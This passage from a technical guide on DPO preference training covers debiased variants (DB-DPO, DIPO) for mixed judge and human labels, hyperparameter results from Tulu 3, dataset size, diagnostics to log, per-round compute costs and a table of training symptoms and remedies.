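| Share of target labels | DPO on mixed labels, Haiku as judge | DB-DPO, Haiku as judge | DPO on mixed labels, GPT as judge | DB-DPO, GPT as judge |
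|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.10 | 69.50 | 69.48 | 69.89 |
| 10% | 67.87 | 73.35 | 70.30 | 72.50 |
| 20% | 71.81 | 74.59 | 71.94 | 74.10 |
| 30% | 72.49 | 76.25 | 72.86 | 74.80 |

With 10% target labels, or about 1,500 pairs, DB-DPO did roughly as well as ordinary DPO did with 30%. It still scored well below DPO trained only on clean labels, which reached 81.56 with Haiku as judge and 77.16 with GPT. Each figure comes from a single training run.

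Xia and colleagues also propose debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to the reference model's, and trains to raise that rate under the usual penalty for drifting. The estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{judge}} - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat z_i - z_i)(u_i - v_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average preference for the trained model on fresh answers. In the sum over human-labelled pairs, *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the human preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and *ẑ<sub>i</sub>* is the same for the judge's preference. The weight *u<sub>i</sub>* compares the pair's probability when the trained model writes the first answer and the reference model writes the second with its probability in the human-labelled data. The weight *v<sub>i</sub>* is defined the same way,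 but with the two models swapped.

On summaries, DIPO's correction raised the win rate from 65.58 to 69.83 with Haiku as judge, but made no clear difference with GPT (67.65 and 67.03). Adding a term for the target labels brought the win rates to 75.75 with Haiku and 72.21 with GPT. That term also halves the effective drift penalty, which may account for some of the gain. DIPO needs new answers and judgements at every step, and DB-DPO did about as well without them, so DB-DPO is more practical to try first.

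### Training settings

Length-normalized DPO divides log-probabilities by answer length, so its betas of 5 or 10 act like much smaller betas in plain DPO. A beta of 5 acts like 0.0125 for a 400-token answer and 0.05 for a 100-token answer. These values are close to the usual range for plain DPO, or below it.

The *Tulu 3* developers compared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from an SFT model with an average of 55.7.

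| Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 2 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized | 10 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized | 15 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized | 5 | 1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 56.1 |
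| Length-normalized | 5 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1 | 57.3 |

They chose length normalization because only that loss improved on the SFT model, but they list no plain DPO run with a single pass. With three passes at the same learning rate, the normalized runs ranged from 46.8 to 55.7, against 55.2 for plain DPO, and none of them beat the SFT model. The results better support using one pass or a low learning rate, since each of the two runs that improved the model did one or the other. Normalization is still sensible when the chosen answers are much longer or shorter than the rejected ones.

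Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss keeps the chosen answers likely. This doesn't suit weak pairs, because their chosen answers aren't worth imitating. The term's weight can be tiny, and *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* uses 0.001.

When training runs for several rounds and the newest model's answers are the chosen ones, restarting each round from the initial model limits the growth of odd traits. Replaying earlier preference pairs, as DICE does, also keeps some labels in the training data that the current model did not help produce.

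The number of pairs is a setting to tune. In *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a competition mathematics test were still improving. Lee and colleagues saw gains with only 1,000 pairs selected for a large difference in quality. A developer can start with a few thousand pairs, save checkpoints during training and choose among them using tests that are not part of the final evaluation.

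That evaluation should include enough human judgments to detect a difference between models. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared models on about 150 prompts, using the majority vote of three assessors for each. DPO beat SFT, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 150 prompts and no ties, a model needs 86 wins to pass the usual one-sided test at the 5% level, and each tie reduces the data available for the test.

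### What to log

The human sample sets a ceiling on reward accuracy. If people agree with 80% of the labels, a model that orders every pair as people would has a reward accuracy of 80%. Its average loss can't fall below 0.50, because it can't tell which labels are wrong. If accuracy on held-out pairs reaches 95%, the model has probably found something other than human preference that predicts the labels. Errors by the readers can raise the ceiling to 87.5% in the example above, but not to 95%.

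A loss near zero within a few steps is an even stronger sign of a shortcut. It is less suspicious when people would order nearly every pair the same way, as when each pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful reply. Benchmarks help tell the two cases apart, because a shortcut raises reward accuracy without improving benchmark scores.

The developer should plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, since the margin between them can grow while both fall. If the chosen answers become less likely, the developer should sample new answers from the model to see what it now produces instead.

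Each round should also include measurements of traits such as length, headings, compliments and invented figures in the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. These should be compared with the initial model's results, because the change from one round to the next may be too small to notice. Some traits need their own test, such as sycophancy, which left almost no sign in Olmo 3's pairs.

### What a round costs

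Wang and colleagues report running times for *SPACE* with 50,000 prompts and a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. In each round, generating the model's own answers took 0.83 hours and training on the pairs for two passes took 3.20 hours. That is about 32 GPU-hours per round, or roughly 160 for five rounds.

Using more of the model's own answers per prompt took much longer and soon stopped helping. With three model answers for every dataset answer, one round took 11.3 hours and reached an average score of 51.25, compared with 50.18 for one round of the standard setting. But two standard rounds took only 8.1 hours and reached 51.48. After three rounds, both settings averaged 51.83.

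A larger model increases the compute needed for DPO more than a larger dataset does. In *Tulu 3*, DPO took 80 GPU-hours for the 8B model on about 271,000 pairs, and more than 1,200 for the 70B model on about 334,000 pairs.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy rises, benchmarks stay flat | Style or source predicts the label | Style classifier for each kind of prompt; reward accuracy against human agreement | Judged labels, or writers who appear on both sides |
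| Loss near zero within a few steps | One writer is always chosen, or rejected answers are cut off | Look for telltale openings and missing endings | Remove truncated answers; use own answers on both sides |
| Chosen log-probability falls | Answers too similar, or very unlikely under the reference model | Sample new answers and see what has gained | Remove similar pairs; run SFT first; add an SFT term or use SPACE's loss |
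| Answers grow longer every round | Longer answers win too often | Human agreement, split by which answer is longer | Limit the length gap; DB-DPO |
| A trait climbs from round to round | The newest model's answers are chosen, and each round builds on the last | Count the trait on fixed prompts against the initial model | Restart from the initial model; run fewer rounds |
| Later rounds lower the scores | The dataset is no longer better than the model, or a small beta magnifies chance | Have people compare dataset answers and own answers again | Stop; raise beta; change the kind of pair |
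| Only the labelling judge sees a gain | The model has learned that judge's taste | A different judge, then people | Correct the labels with a human-labelled set |
| Hardly anything changes | Too little difference in quality, or many random errors | Gap in judge scores; human agreement | Weaker rejected answers; more prompts |
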